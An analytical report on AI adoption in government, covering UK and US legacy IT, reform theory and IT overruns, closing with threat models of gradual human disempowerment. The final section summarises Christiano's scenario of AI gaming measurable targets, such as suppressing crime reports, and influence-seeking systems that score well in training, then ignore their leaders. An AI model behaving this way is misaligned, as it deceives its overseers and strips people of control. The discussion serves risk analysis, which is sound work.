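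How much change a department will accept also depends on the starting point. If the office paid no claims automatically, even the department that favours 10 would accept anything up to 20. But once a few tools had taken the office from 0 to 10, that department would have what it wanted and would refuse to go further. Piecemeal substitution can therefore remove the agreement that a larger change would need, even if undoing the substitution would take no effort.

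Real redesigns involve many questions at once, which gives people more to trade. The tax authority might open its records if the benefits office helped it find undeclared wages. The theory is also about consent, so a governor can use it to work out which plans would pass but not whether anybody knows how to carry them out.

### Does AI add people who can refuse?

Buying five AI tools gives the benefits office five suppliers to deal with. None of them has a legal veto over public policy, but a supplier can refuse to add a tenth code for leaving a job until its contract ends, or charge a great deal to add it. Most suppliers would agree for the right price, though, which makes them easier to deal with than a federal department that objects in principle. They become more like true veto players when the customer has no alternative. English councils, for example, buy their software for children's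 social care from three main companies and keep each system for a median of ten years, so the companies have little reason to improve their products.

Owners of data may be harder to persuade because they often worry more about blame than money. The British review found that organisations feared damage to their reputations if shared data led to mistakes. *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), from DSIT, then Britain's technology department, reports that agreements to share data can take months or years. An AI tool that needs records from three agencies could therefore depend on the consent of all three, and any of them might later object to a new use.

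Having its own tool gives a unit less power than one might expect. The head of document check could already lobby against closing the unit before it had any software. The tool gives the head a contract and perhaps some good statistics to defend, but no new right to refuse the closure.

Automation also removes some people who could resist a redesign, such as clerks whose union agreement lets them refuse a transfer to other work. This makes change easier only if the clerks would have opposed it. They might have been its strongest supporters, especially if they were tired of asking for unnecessary letters.

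Buying AI tools probably makes agreement on reforms harder more often than it makes agreement impossible. This is an inference from how suppliers and agencies generally behave, because there is little direct evidence on whether agencies with more AI tools find it harder to agree.

### What Britain found when it looked

Britain is a useful test because few people or institutions can formally veto its government's plans. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority and a united party can pass most laws without another party's consent. If formal vetoes were the main obstacle to redesigning public services, Britain should be good at it.

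The review of digital government suggests otherwise. Its team surveyed more than 500 leaders, collected data covering over 100 organisations, and talked to more than 65 people and bodies inside and outside government. Much of the evidence comes from leaders describing their own organisations, and people who run technology have an interest in saying it needs more money. But the review is the broadest picture available, and many of its findings are easy to check.

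A 2021 count, for example, found 44 separate accounts and ways for people to prove their identity to the government. Each service presumably needed a way to recognise its users, and it made sense for each to build its own, but together they left the public with dozens of passwords. This happened without AI, but it is close to what people fear from piecemeal AI adoption.

The review's five root causes explain why nobody stopped this kind of duplication:

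- **Leadership:** senior officials gained little in pay or promotion from making services more reliable, and only four central departments had a digital leader on their executive committees.
- **Structure:** public bodies were independent and had few ways to buy services from one another, so most built their own systems.
- **Measurement:** nobody consistently recorded how well digital services worked or what they cost.
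- **Talent:** the government paid technical specialists less than private firms did, and limits on staff numbers pushed it towards contractors.
- **Funding:** new programmes got money more easily than the maintenance of old ones.

The limits on staff numbers were especially expensive. Of the roughly £26 billion the public sector spent on technology in 2023, £14.5 billion, or 55 per cent, went to contractors, consultants and companies that run systems for it, and only about £5 billion went to permanent staff. Contractors cost an average of £182,000 a year each, three times as much as permanent employees, and often left with what they had learned. Only 28 per cent of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers' performance.

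The review also found that nobody had a complete record of old systems, even for central government. It estimated that 28 per cent of central departments' systems were legacy, up from 26 per cent the year before, but this relied on organisations' own answers, which ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. About 15 per cent of respondents could not even guess. Even someone with complete authority over the British state would therefore have had to start by finding out which systems it had.

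### How far the central units got

Britain had tried to solve these problems centrally before. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK in 2012 as a single website for public information, and within three years it had replaced 1,882 separate sites. GDS also built One Login, a shared sign-in system that had more than 3 million accounts and covered 50 services by October 2024. The government expected to invest about £305 million in it and gain £1.75 billion in benefits over five years.

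In 2021 the government moved part of GDS into a new Central Digital and Data Office, which set strategy, checked departments' technology spending and tried to improve the 75 most important services. It also began identifying the riskiest old systems, but the review found it had not made enough lasting progress in fixing them.

The review blames a lack of steady support from senior people, uneven funding and a focus on central departments instead of the whole public sector. The kind of task also mattered, because a department could move its web pages to GOV.UK or use a shared sign-in without changing how it decided benefit claims. Replacing the system that decided those claims would have required the department's staff, money and consent, which the central units had no power to command. Even their joint contracts for buying technology were optional and covered less than half of the public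 sector's digital spending with outside companies.

### What has changed since the review

The government published its blueprint on the same day as the review, in January 2025. The blueprint combined the central teams into a larger GDS within the technology department, and promised more shared systems, better-paid specialists and funding that did not stop when a project ended. The new centre was to be "collegiate" and work in partnership with departments. The money would depend on "the usual terms of trade between departments". The blueprint therefore gave the centre more responsibilities but not much more power over departments.

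Government Digital Service followed in January 2026 with a detailed roadmap, *Our roadmap for modern digital government*, which reported good progress on five early projects, including a GOV.UK app. In *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop and Rowland pointed out that strategies in 2005 and 2013 had also promised personalised services built around users, and that the roadmap still lacked an adequate plan for delivering them.

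Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed in June that there was no clear plan (*Rewiring the state*, 2026). It called the review's estimate of £45 billion a year in possible savings over-optimistic, and thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on suppliers such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

The think tank Re:State proposed stronger measures in May. *From legacy to leadership* (Ganesharatnam and Hill, 2026) called for a Digital Modernisation Taskforce. Re:State's other main proposals include yearly reports by senior officials on the risks from old systems, and central money to match what public bodies spend on replacements (Lagonsin, 2026, *Re:State calls for taskforce to modernise government IT*). Match-funding is perhaps the most promising, because it gives departments a reason to agree, so the centre needs less power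 to force them. Re:State also warned that departments keep adding new technology on top of weak old systems (Horton, 2026, *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul*).

Progress on the missing record has been slow since the government suspended its reporting on old systems in 2025. The roadmap set autumn 2026 as the deadline for a new method of recording them, and Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* reported in July that GDS had published one. This is a real step forward, but departments still have to fill in the record.

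Then, in July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department, leaving it unclear where GDS would go, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). In September the Russian technology news site CNews reported that GDS was moving to its third department in three years (*Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство*, 2026). *Digital disruption* (2026), a commentary in Civil Service World, called the break-up baffling in terms of digital reform.

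The government has also created a OneGov Delivery Agency. In *The new OneGov Delivery Agency could turn around the most troubled parts* (2026), Civil Service World was hopeful but thought it too early to say whether the agency would transform anything. A prime minister can rearrange the centre of government quickly, and doing so can interrupt a ten-year redesign that an earlier prime minister started.

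### The American budget office

The United States has more formal veto players than Britain, but it too has struggled even to list its old systems. The American problem was more a failure to use authority than a lack of it.

In 2016 GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies to identify the old systems they most needed to replace. OMB agreed and drafted guidance, but in 2023 GAO told Congress that OMB still had not issued it. In 2024 OMB argued that it had already done enough. FedScoop's *GAO wants OMB to prioritize agencies’ FedRAMP use, modernization and more* explains that OMB was relying on 2018 guidance about managing risks to especially valuable systems. GAO replied that this guidance did not require agencies to identify all the old systems that needed replacing. OMB had still not acted by July 2025, so GAO turned to Congress.

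OMB also had stronger powers that it did not use. FITARA requires it to refuse further development money for a major project that is still high-risk a year after a formal review, until the agency has dealt with the causes. GAO checked this and two of the law's other requirements on high-risk projects, and found that OMB was not following any of them. OMB replied that no project met the legal test for having its funding refused, although GAO had identified the projects using OMB's own guidance. OMB also said it had replaced the yearly reviews with a simpler process because of tight budgets and a heavier workload.

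OMB acts on some of GAO's advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent in August, says OMB had carried out 11 high-priority recommendations in two years. But OMB's overall implementation rate was 50 per cent, compared with 77 per cent across the government for recommendations made five years earlier. In the letter, GAO asked OMB to concentrate on fraud, improper payments and a list of federal programmes, and did not mention old computer systems.

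OMB can also try to impose a common system. In August 2026 it circulated a draft policy that would require agencies to offer Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, on their websites, according to FedScoop's *Draft OMB memo mandates agency use of Login-dot-gov on government websites* (2026). Agencies could keep other ways of signing in, which should make the policy easier to accept but would leave some duplication in place.

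The people who would use this authority also change often. Thousands of technologists had already left the government when Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, left in 2026 to return to Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). Congress may put more pressure on agencies next year. A Democratic congressman wants the incoming majority to bring back public scorecards on agencies' technology (Wakeman, 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*).

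### Did AI take the authority away?

The fifth premise of the argument about piecemeal automation is that eventually no actor will have the authority, knowledge and means to redesign the system. The British and American records support part of this. Authority was often scattered or unused, and the central units usually lacked the knowledge and money to make much use of the authority they had. But most of this came before the recent wave of AI. Britain had 44 ways to prove identity by 2021, and GAO gave OMB its advice in 2016, so AI tools can't have caused either problem.

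The records also don't show that a redesign was impossible. GDS replaced almost 1,900 websites, three departments worked together on the EU Settlement Scheme, and OMB had legal powers it could have used. In these cases the authority existed, or a coalition could assemble it, but only for a limited task or while somebody senior cared about it. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better than it supports premise five.

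AI could still make the problem worse. A government that already spends nearly three times as much on contractors, consultants and outside operators as on its own technical staff is in a poor position to bargain with five more suppliers. If it also loses the clerks who knew how the office worked, a minister who finally gets the authority may have nobody to advise them on how to use it. But refusing to buy the tools would not fix this, because the head of the benefits office had no power over the tax authority's records even before the office had a chatbot.

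## Is it better to change a system step by step or all at once?

Losing the ability to redesign the benefits office matters only if somebody would have used that ability well. Premise six of the argument assumes that somebody would. But several influential writers have argued that ambitious planners usually make things worse, and that people are safer when a government can only change a little at a time.

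### The case for small steps

In a 1940 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. A utopian engineer draws a blueprint for a whole society and tries to build it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evil and changes one institution to reduce it. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces the lecture for programmers who like to discard old software and start again.

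Popper preferred piecemeal engineers because their mistakes do limited damage and are fairly easy to put right. Their mistakes are also easier to trace. In a later passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine tuning policy*, he wrote that a careful reformer avoids changes so complex that nobody can "disentangle causes and effects". A utopian engineer inconveniences so many people for so long that he has to learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have helped him see what was going wrong. The work will probably also take longer than his lifetime, and if his successors want something else, people will have suffered for nothing.

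Popper expected the reply that engineers design entire machines and factories in advance. He said they can do this because they have already built many machines and corrected the faults in them.

Popper's argument allows more redesign than it seems to. His examples of piecemeal reform include new blueprints for health insurance and education, so rebuilding one benefits office would count as piecemeal. The line between piecemeal and wholesale change is also hard to draw. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first classed even the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. It is more useful to ask, as Popper did, how much damage a mistake could do and whether anybody could trace it than to classify the change.

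The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case about ordinary officials in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator should rank everything society values, list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets, and work out which one achieves the most. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this, so real administrators compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and work out what they want as they go. Lindblom thought this was sensible because past steps help them predict the results of similar ones, and they can often correct small errors quickly. He admitted that they may miss an excellent policy because their previous steps do not lead towards it.

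The political scientist James C. Scott described several sweeping redesigns that failed in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. In East Africa, officials moved people who farmed by complicated local rules into neat villages with schools and wells. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) recounts that the crops died and the villagers left, and governments kept forcing them back.

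Scott objected to planners with enough power to ignore the people who know a place. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes his position as anti-authoritarian rather than opposed to science or modern life. A minister who redesigned the benefits office without hearing about the cannery workers would be making the mistake he described. On this view, it may be good if no minister has the power to redesign the office that way.

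But Scott's argument also counts against buying five AI tools separately. Sorting claims into the chatbot's nine codes made them easier to count but lost details that adjudicators needed. Separate purchases can erase local practice as thoroughly as a grand plan, and people may have no planner to complain to.

### When do small steps correct themselves?

Changing a system step by step lets an institution correct its mistakes only if it can undo each step, see the step's effects, and reach a better arrangement through steps it is willing to take.

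The economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav argue that American health care developed through repeated patches, each of which created problems that called for another patch, and they want to start again. Econlib's commentary accepts their history but finds their proposals unconvincing. It points out that piecemeal reform works best where feedback is quick and accurate, the rules stay the same and somebody has a reason to act on what they learn. Health policy mostly lacks these conditions. But anyone redesigning the whole system would have the same poor feedback, which is a reason to be pessimistic about large reforms as well as small ones.

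An AI purchase is usually easy to undo at first. In the chatbot's first month, the office still has its intake clerks and can go back to the old form within days. Two years later, the clerks have left and the payment office relies on code 7, so the small step is now hard to reverse, although nobody has made another decision.

Some effects are much easier to see than others. The head of intake will know within a day whether telephone queues are shorter, but wrongful refusals are discovered months later, and only if people appeal or somebody checks.

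Small steps also tend to have small effects, which are harder to detect. Suppose an office checks the documents for 4,000 claims a week. Clerks made mistakes in 5 per cent of claims and a new tool makes mistakes in 6 per cent, which adds about 2,000 mistakes a year. The office would have to recheck about 8,000 of the clerks' cases and 8,000 of the tool's to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the tool's error rate were 10 per cent, about 430 of each would be enough. The office would therefore notice quickly if a tool were much worse than the clerks, but could keep a slightly worse one for years. If two tools start in the same month, the office may not be able to tell which one caused the extra mistakes.

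The last condition fails when the office is at a local optimum, as in the earlier example, where fetching wage records helped only once the office had also abolished the document check. An office that reverses every step that looks like a failure will never have both changes in place.

Some AI purchases meet all these conditions. If the appeals office buys a tool that only transcribes hearings, it can keep the recordings, compare a few transcripts with them each week, and cancel the contract without affecting anybody else. It doesn't need a redesigner to do that. A tool that recommends who is eligible doesn't meet all the conditions if the office dismisses its adjudicators once the tool is working. The office can make such a purchase safer by keeping some of the adjudicators, rechecking a sample of decisions, and starting one tool at a time.

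### How often do large computer projects go wrong?

The record of large computer projects gives some support to the advocates of small steps. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects with an average cost of $167 million, 92 per cent of them at public agencies. The average project went 27 per cent over budget, but one in six went over by an average of 200 per cent and took almost 70 per cent longer than planned. The others must therefore have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average.

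The clothing company Levi Strauss had one of the worst experiences when it replaced its incompatible national systems with a single one. It expected the project to cost less than $5 million. During the switch it couldn't fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week, and in 2008 it took a charge of $192.5 million.

In *Overspend?*, a later analysis of public projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found much the same pattern. The typical project met its budget but took 24 per cent longer than expected, and 18 per cent of projects went more than 25 per cent over budget. Each extra year of work added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, which is a good reason to keep projects short.

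The largest of these studies is Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues' *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), which covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Among the 4,677 with usable data on overruns, the median project cost exactly its budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget. Overruns follow a power law among projects that cost more than twice their budget. If x is the actual cost divided by the budget, the probability density falls in proportion to x^−2.3, so the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−1.3.

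Under the power law, about 41 per cent of the projects that reach twice their budget will reach four times their budget, and about 41 per cent of those will reach eight times. Managers often assume a normal distribution, under which further doublings would quickly become almost impossible. The most extreme overruns were even more common than the power law predicts.

The true figures are probably worse, since the researchers left out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part. But the figures cover small projects as well as grand redesigns. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small piece of workflow software that was supposed to cost $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000. None of these studies compared redesigning an institution with changing it in small steps.

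Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns get so large because the parts of a computer system depend on one another, so a fault in one spreads to others. They showed in a simulation that this could produce the pattern, but they did not show that it actually did. If they are right, a redesign is most dangerous when a system's parts depend heavily on one another, which is also when it is most valuable.

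In the earlier benefits office example, redesigning before automating was worth 20 minus a changeover cost of 2, while automating piece by piece was worth 14. An average overrun of 27 per cent would raise the changeover cost to about 2.5, which hardly changes the comparison. Redesign would be the worse choice only if the changeover cost more than 6, or three times its budget. The worst sixth of projects cost three times their budget on average, so the risk is real, but it may be worth taking if the office can survive a bad result and the new process works.

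Even switching everything on the same day can succeed. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Emirates Bank replaced its core system while merging with another bank, which doubled the size of the project. It changed its branches, cash machines, call centres and website all at once. The project finished only 7 per cent late and 18 per cent over its original budget. The bank had refused to add new features, kept its team together and built the system in separate modules.

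### Universal Credit

Britain began redesigning its benefits system in 2010. Universal Credit was meant to replace six working-age benefits, which cost £67 billion a year, with a single payment that would adjust automatically as people earned more, using earnings figures from the tax authority. This is close to the redesign that the imaginary benefits office needs.

Universal Credit started very badly. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), the Department for Work and Pensions planned a national launch for October 2013, although its usual methods would have taken until April 2015. It could not explain how it had chosen the date. The department tried to develop the software and the policy at the same time, using a method it had not used before on this scale. By April 2013 it had spent £425 million, including £303 million on computer systems, and in May it decided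 to write off £34 million of those systems. By the end of July, a pilot had taken only about 1,000 new claims, all of the simplest kind.

Popper would have predicted some of Universal Credit's problems. Reviewers found a "fortress" mentality and a "good news" culture inside the programme that made it hard to raise problems. Five people had been in charge of it since mid-2012. But Popper worried about leaders becoming too attached to their blueprint, and the department barely had one. Reviewers repeatedly warned that it had no detailed account of how Universal Credit was supposed to work. Without one, the department could not agree how to keep claimants' transactions secure, and in October 2012 the Cabinet Office rejected its plans for hardware and networks.

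The government stopped and reorganised the Universal Credit programme in early 2013. The department then kept using its existing systems to take claims and learn from them while its own staff built and tested a better service, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014). The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit progress update* judged this approach sounder but slower and more expensive.

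A redesign can also cause lock-in. By 2018 Universal Credit had only 10 per cent of the claimants eventually expected, and each claim cost £699 to run, against a target of £173 by 2024–25. PoliticsHome's *Universal Credit ‘may cost more to run’ than old benefits system* reports that the auditors still saw "no practical choice" but to continue, because going back would be so complicated and expensive.

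The project did eventually work. Universal Credit had 6.3 million claimants in December 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). The department put the total cost of introducing it at £2.9 billion, up from the £2.4 billion it had expected in 2013. The project was originally due to finish by 2017, but the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2024) said at a hearing that completion had slipped to 2028. Ministers later brought this forward, and in November 2024 they planned to close the old benefits by the end of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

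Replacing six older benefits with Universal Credit clearly made it faster to change payments. The government announced a £20-a-week rise in Universal Credit in March 2020, and it took effect in April. Working Tax Credit, one of the six older benefits, rose by the same amount, but others, such as Jobseeker's Allowance, did not. This flexibility alone does not justify a redesign, because the Department for Work and Pensions also made its older systems much easier to update by moving them to modern equipment. However, it could not have merged the six benefits by doing that. The department's evaluations also found that people on Universal Credit were more likely to be in work after claiming than people on the old benefits.

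Universal Credit gives premise six some support, since a government had the power to redesign its benefits and used that power to achieve something useful. But even under the November 2024 plan, the redesign takes about 16 years, and the version that worked was the one the department built and tested in stages.

### Replacing one part at a time

Successful replacements usually get less attention than failures. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) describes five successful ones, each of which took about three to four and a half years.

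| Agency | What it changed | When | Main benefit it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Translated its supply system from COBOL to Java | 2015–2018 | Saved $25 million a year in hosting costs |
| Department of Education | Closed its system for combining student loans and moved the work to another existing system | 2012–2016 | Fewer mistakes on applications and fewer contractors to oversee |
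| Department of Homeland Security | Moved email and other services to shared cloud systems | 2012–2016 | Saved $1.6 billion in total |
| Treasury | Rebuilt the system that collects overdue debts from government payments | 2011–2014 | Collected $759 million in overdue debts |
| Social Security Administration | Rebuilt its records of people who manage benefits for others | 2011–2016 | Made signs of fraud easier to find |

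GAO chose these from 94 examples that agencies had described as successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often replacements succeed. GAO did ask the agencies' inspectors general whether any audit contradicted the claims. The student loan case is especially relevant because the department found that another system could do the job, rather than building a new version of the old one. It also filled in part of the application form with data the government already had.

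An agency can also replace a large system one part at a time while keeping it running. Programmers call this the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and gradually takes its place. The method depends on a fixed interface between each part and its neighbours.

Suppose the benefits office wants to check claims against tax records instead of payslips. It first puts a small program in front of the document check. The other units send their claims to this program and don't need to know how the claims are checked. For now, the program passes every claim to the old check. When the new check is ready, the program sends it copies of the same claims for a month, and staff compare the results. Then it sends 5 per cent of simple claims to the new check alone, and later half. If anything goes wrong, staff can send the claims back to the old check the same afternoon. The office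 closes the old check when it no longer needs it.

Popper would have had little reason to object to this. Each step is easy to reverse, and if results suddenly get worse, there is only one recent change to blame. The office pays for two checks for a while, but nobody has to wait for a benefit.

The weakness is the fixed interface. If every unit must keep receiving one of nine codes for leaving a job, the office could replace all its software without getting rid of the codes. Somebody has to decide when to change the interface and notice when two parts should become one. They also have to make sure the office closes the old parts, or it will pay for both indefinitely. Sometimes a step makes things worse for a while, such as paying for wage records while the old document check is still running, and they must defend it even though no head of unit has a reason to.

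The office therefore needs somebody responsible for the overall plan. A system can be changed quickly or slowly, with or without a plan. Emirates Bank switched everything at once with a clear plan, while Universal Credit first failed without one, even though its pilot was tiny. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that a plan matters more than speed. The plan can be incomplete, and whoever is responsible for it should expect to revise it. But they need to know how the parts fit together, and they need authority over the interfaces and enough money to finish. Even somebody who agrees with everything Popper wrote should regret losing such a person or team.

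### Keeping a later redesign possible

An office that automates now can make itself easier to redesign later. Scott's general advice, quoted in Working Library's *Take small steps*, was to take small, reversible steps that leave room for surprises. He assumed that people who join later will know how to improve the design. He also borrowed a line from the conservationist Aldo Leopold: "The first rule of intelligent tinkering is to keep all the parts." There are several ways to apply this advice to automation, although the evidence for most is indirect.

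Open interfaces are easiest to agree on before the first purchase. The office would publish the format of its claim record and buy only tools that can read and write it. This might delay the first tool by several months. The office would need a procedure for changing the format, or it would be stuck with the nine codes. Estonia offers some evidence that this works. Its agencies have exchanged data through a shared system called X-Road since 2001, so each can rebuild its own database as long as it still answers requests in the agreed form.

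Exit terms in a contract should give the office its data, its decision logs and some help with moving to a competitor. A supplier may charge more for this. The terms are also worth little if nobody tests them, because an export can leave out something important or arrive in a form that no other tool can read. The office could test them by loading its export into a rival's tool once a year, which would take some staff time but show whether it could leave. There is no good measure of how much such terms save, but English councils tend to keep the same social care software for about ten years, which suggests that offices stay with a supplier when leaving is hard.

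A register would list every automated decision, the data it uses and everyone who relies on the result. Writing an entry might take a few hours, but keeping the list accurate takes work every year, and governments may stop doing it, as Britain did for a time with its reporting on old systems. Without a register, inspectors could not find out which IRS projects depended on the agency's new tax engine. But managers can't report uses they don't know about, such as the payment office's reliance on code 7. The office could find some of these by blanking one field at a time in a test copy of its systems and seeing what stops working.

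Keeping staff who can still do the work is more expensive. If 80 clerks each checked 50 claims a week, the office could keep eight of them to check a random tenth of all claims by hand. It would give up a tenth of the wages it had hoped to save, but those eight could train others in an emergency or explain to a redesigner why a rule exists. They would also recheck 8,000 claims in 20 weeks, enough for one of the two samples needed to detect a one-percentage-point rise in mistakes. Canada's Phoenix pay system shows how expensive it can be to let experienced staff go too early, though its managers made many other mistakes.

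Governments can also set a date by which they must replace each system. Under Estonia's "no legacy" policy, public bodies should not rely on important computer systems that are more than 13 years old. An agency with 26 important systems would replace about two a year, so it would always have staff with recent practice. But it would sometimes have to replace software that still works. Setting a deadline also does not fund the replacement, and the effect of Estonia's rule is hard to separate from the country's other advantages, including its small size.

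Fixed dates can also do harm. Universal Credit's launch date put the department under pressure to move before it knew what it was building, and the National Audit Office told it not to let arbitrary time pressures drive its decisions. A better rule would set a date by which an agency must either present a funded plan to replace the old system or explain publicly why it should keep it. The people running the tests would then decide when to switch. For AI tools, the rule should also cover interfaces, because an agency may get a new model every year without ever reconsidering the form in which it receives claims.

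Finally, the office could rehearse a return to manual work. It receives 800 claims a day, and its eight clerks can check ten each, so switching off the document tool for a day would leave it 720 claims behind. It would do better to rehearse with a small batch and decide which claims it would handle first in a real failure. Hospitals hold similar drills for when their electronic records are unavailable. A rehearsal mainly protects the service, but the office would also learn which steps nobody remembers how to do, while a retired clerk may still be available to explain them.

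None of these measures would give the office control over the tax authority's records, but they would make that control more useful to whoever eventually gets it. An office that cannot afford them all should start with interfaces and exit terms, because suppliers have most reason to agree to them before they have won the contract. The eight clerks will be the hardest to protect, because in a good year the finance ministry will see eight salaries with no apparent benefit.

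## Could this lead to a lasting loss of human control?

A benefits office that nobody can redesign harms the people who depend on it, but most of society can carry on as before. Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if the economy, the state and culture all handed their work to AI in the same gradual way. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people could permanently lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system ever plotted against them. They make six claims:

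1. Large systems such as governments and economies mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
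4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of this happens, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument depends most on its second claim. Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to reject every application from a town that voted for the opposition. Some clerks would refuse, others would call a newspaper, and people in the town might stop paying their taxes. A sensible minister would expect this and not give the order. An AI tool would probably obey unless its maker had trained it to refuse, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little if the town stopped paying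 taxes.

Governments have always needed taxes, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. They contrast this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need less from the public, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is still a democracy despite its oil, but it was already one before the oil was found. The comparison therefore suggests that automation would worsen a government's incentives, but it doesn't show that democracy would end.

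The economy works in a similar way. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumers accounted for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and workers had received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would have less reason to produce what people without wages need. Rising pay would not rule this out, because in one scenario in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

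People might also lose influence without getting poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. A government could give everyone a generous income while AI systems made almost every important decision. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses could pay more for them.

Needing people's work doesn't guarantee that an institution will treat them well, though. Slave owners depended on their slaves' labour. People are safer when they can withhold something an institution needs, and whether they can depends on laws and force as much as on technology. The history in the paper therefore supports the narrower claim that AI could remove one important source of protection.

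### Why one institution might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. If citizens lived on government payments instead, the government would have power over them, and they would have to hope that it stayed generous. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation would gain more control over what voters hear.

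Harm can also spread through the connections between institutions. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and they would have more money to spend on it as AI replaced more people.

The tobacco example also shows that a correction can succeed after a long delay, since governments did eventually restrict smoking. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters and doctors still had influence at the time. Their argument is weaker if the institutions change at very different speeds, because a government that still depends on its citizens could act before it loses its reason to do so.

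### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, people lose control to AI that pursues goals that are easy to measure. Police forces want less crime, for example, but reported crime is easier to measure, and a very capable system could reduce it by discouraging people from reporting crimes. In the second part, people lose control to AI systems that seek influence. Training would tend to keep such systems, because scoring well in training is a good way for them to gain influence. Leaders might one day find that the automated institutions under them ignore their orders.

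*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how humans could lose control as companies compete to produce more and faster. In its main scenario, companies automate their managers, then their engineers, and trade increasingly with other automated companies because people are too slow. Humans also lose control in Critch's other versions, where engineers are automated first or banks automate themselves instead of being replaced. If he is right, fixing one company or one AI system won't help much, because another will take its place.

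Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, attributes the loss of human control to smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which accumulate until society is too fragile to recover from a shock. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to institutions no longer needing people.

These differences affect what would help. Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers failed to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if researchers succeeded, because an AI that does what a company or ministry intends makes it easier for that institution to do without everyone else.

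### Losing influence and losing the ability to redesign

Gradual disempowerment is easy to confuse with the worry about redesign, but an institution can have either problem without the other:

| | Some actor could redesign it | Nobody could redesign it |
|---|---|---|
| **People have influence over it** | A benefits office with a capable department and a determined elected government | An office stuck with old software, whose staff still listen to claimants and pay them correctly |
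| **People have little influence over it** | An automated police force that a dictator can reorganise in a week | An automated state that nobody can change, including its rulers |

Replacing the IRS's old tax file has taken decades, but people still run the agency, and an elected Congress still decides what taxes to charge. We can therefore learn little from old computer systems about whether people are losing influence. A dictator's police force, by contrast, might have excellent software, clear records and short contracts with its suppliers. All the measures that keep a single institution easy to redesign would then help the dictator.

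The two problems are much worse together than either is alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently having no realistic way to regain it. Suppose an institution drifts 2 points further from what people want each year, and people correct a fraction r of the total gap each year. The gap settles at 2/r, where the yearly correction equals the yearly drift. That is 4 points if people correct half the gap each year, and 20 if they correct a tenth. If nobody can correct any of it, the gap grows forever, however slow the drift.

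An institution can therefore drift constantly and still serve people tolerably well, as long as somebody keeps correcting it. The worry about redesign is that r could fall because nobody has the authority, knowledge or means to make corrections. Gradual disempowerment adds that the actors who could make them may no longer have a reason to. In the dictator's case, the public's loss of control could last just as long even though a redesign was possible.

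No one has ever been in a position to redesign civilisation as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, and that its resilience has come from having many parts that fail in different ways. If one country's benefits system goes wrong, another country's may show how to fix it. This would be less likely if both countries bought tools with the same faults from one supplier, or if their tools picked up bad behaviour from one another.

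### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

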